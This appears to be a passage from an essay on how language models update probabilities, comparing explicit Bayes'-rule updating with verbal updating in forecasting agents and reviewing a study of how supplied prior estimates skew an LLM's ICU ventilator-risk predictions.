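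### Bayes' rule against updating in words

*Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* compares two ways of updating on the same search results. In one, a language model keeps a probability and a written summary of the evidence for and against, and revises both after each search. The other is the explicit use of Bayes' rule with an evidence exponent of 0.35, mentioned earlier. Here a language model rates, from 0 to 10, how typical the search results would be if the answer were yes, and again if it were no. With r₁ and r₀ as the two ratings, the system uses

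log likelihood ratio = log [(r₁ + 0.5) / (r₀ + 0.5)]

Adding 0.5 prevents infinite ratios, but it also limits the ratio to 10.5/0.5, or 21. Raising 21 to the power 0.35 gives 2.9, so no single search can take a forecast from 50% to more than 74%.

The value of 0.35 gave the best score on the same 80 questions that the comparison uses. It doesn't come from any measurement of how much the evidence overlaps. The best value also depended on what the rating prompt included. When the prompt included the full search history, the best value was 0, which means that the system scored best when it didn't use its own ratings.

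| Method | Brier score | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Starting forecast (market price or 50%) | 0.136 | 0.117 |
| Bayes' rule with an exponent of 0.35 | 0.117 | 0.103 |
| Updating in words | 0.088 | 0.083 |

Explicit updating improved the Brier score by only about two fifths as much as updating in words, even though its exponent had been tuned on the test questions. The ratings are a more likely cause than Bayes' rule itself, because no method has a better expected Brier score when the priors and likelihoods are correct. The ratings reflect how typical a page seems rather than the probability of finding it, and the cap weakens decisive evidence. The differences in ECE are harder to interpret, since the 80 questions produced only 154 outcomes. In the earlier example, even a perfectly calibrated model had an expected ECE of about 0.07 on 200 questions.

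In one run, a model that updated in words forecast whether the website WorldAtlas would display the name "Gulf of America" before July 2025. It started at 50% and lowered its forecast to 5% after a search suggested that attempts to rename places usually fail. It then found the executive order changing the name, learned that Google Maps had changed its label, and raised its forecast to 65%. This increase multiplied the odds by 35, about twelve times the most that explicit updating allows for one search.

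After several inconclusive searches, the model lowered its forecast from 65% to 28% as it submitted its answer. It had found nothing new in that step, but it started giving weight to the site's use of static map images, which take a long time to change. The correct answer was no, so the drop improved the forecast. An evidence exponent can't describe such a change, because no new evidence arrived.

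*MedClarify* (2026), a medical system that asks follow-up questions to reach a diagnosis, updates its probabilities with Bayes' rule and then uses temperature scaling to make them less extreme. This applies a joint exponent below 1 to the prior and the new evidence, weakening both. If the system uses the result as its next prior, early answers lose influence with each further question.

### False risks in patient records

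The strength of the evidence in a patient record is hard to measure, but researchers can hold the evidence fixed and change the prior. Zeng and Zhang (2026) did this in *Large language models exhibit unreliable updating of clinical judgment*, using records from 2,000 intensive-care patients, half of whom later needed a ventilator. At several points in each patient's first day, Qwen3-8B estimated the risk that the patient would need a ventilator within 24 hours. The prompt included a supposed earlier estimate, which the researchers set to 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% without changing anything else.

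Each ten-point increase in the risk supplied to the model raised its answer by about three points on average. Going from 10% to 90% raised it by 26.2 points. In a second experiment, on the risk of needing drugs to support blood pressure, the same change raised it by 24.5 points. The average absolute error was 58.8 points when the supplied risk was 90% for a patient who didn't need a ventilator within 24 hours, or 10% for one who did. It was 32.6 points when the supplied risk was 90% for a patient who needed one, or 10% for one who didn't.

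The correct change in the answer depends on where the earlier estimate came from. If it reflected separate information missing from the prompt, it should get full weight under Bayes' rule, and the log-odds should differ by 4.39 between the two extremes. A 26-point difference centred on 50% would correspond to a prior exponent of only about 0.24. But the prompt already summarised the patient's measurements from the previous 24 hours, which covered the whole stay so far. An earlier estimate based on those measurements would add almost no information, so the correct exponent would be close to 0.

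Zeng and Zhang also gave the model its own earlier assessment instead of an invented one. This increased the absolute error in 46.2% of cases and reduced it in 30.3%, compared with judging the current record alone. The average error rose in all eight models tested, which had 4 to 32 billion parameters. Part of the increase in Qwen3-8B may come from a general rise in its estimates, which were 9.5 points higher on average with the earlier assessment. At least half the cases involved no ventilator in the next 24 hours, where any rise in the estimate increases the error.

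The model predicted poorly even without its earlier assessment. Its AUROC was 0.545 without the assessment and 0.541 with it, both close to the chance level of 0.5. Its Brier score was 0.281 without the assessment and 0.284 with it, both worse than the 0.25 it would have scored by always answering 50%. Zeng and Zhang don't report a calibration error, but a Brier score above 0.25 implies miscalibration, because the uncertainty term in Murphy's partition can't exceed 0.25. The experiment is good evidence that a supplied prior changes the model's answers, but because the model predicted poorly, it is weak evidence about how a prior would affect a model that predicted well.

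In another test, the researchers kept the earlier assessment fixed and changed the patient's breathing rate, oxygen saturation and oxygen supply. Small, medium and large deteriorations raised the estimated risk by 16, 31 and 45 points. The corresponding improvements lowered it by 12, 19 and 26. The model still responded more strongly to medium and large deteriorations than to the matching improvements after the researchers divided each shift in estimated risk by the distance the estimate could have moved in that direction.

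Equal changes in measurements need not be equally strong evidence, so this asymmetry may not be a failure, as Zeng and Zhang claim it is. For example, an oxygen saturation of 97% can fall by seven points but rise by only three. Without likelihood ratios, nobody can tell which of the model's responses were too large or too small. The model did handle repetition well, leaving 97% of its estimates unchanged when the prompt only restated earlier measurements.

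Forecasting agents can also rely too much on a starting forecast they are given. *FutureSim* gave several agents the initial forecasts of the weakest one, and even the more capable agents failed to revise them enough to beat the score for making no prediction. This fits the small positive Martingale Scores that He and colleagues found on forecasting questions. Warning a model may not correct this. When Zeng and Zhang told Qwen3-8B that its earlier assessment could be wrong or out of date, its estimates moved only 1.3 points further from that assessment on average, and its average error rose by 0.4 points.
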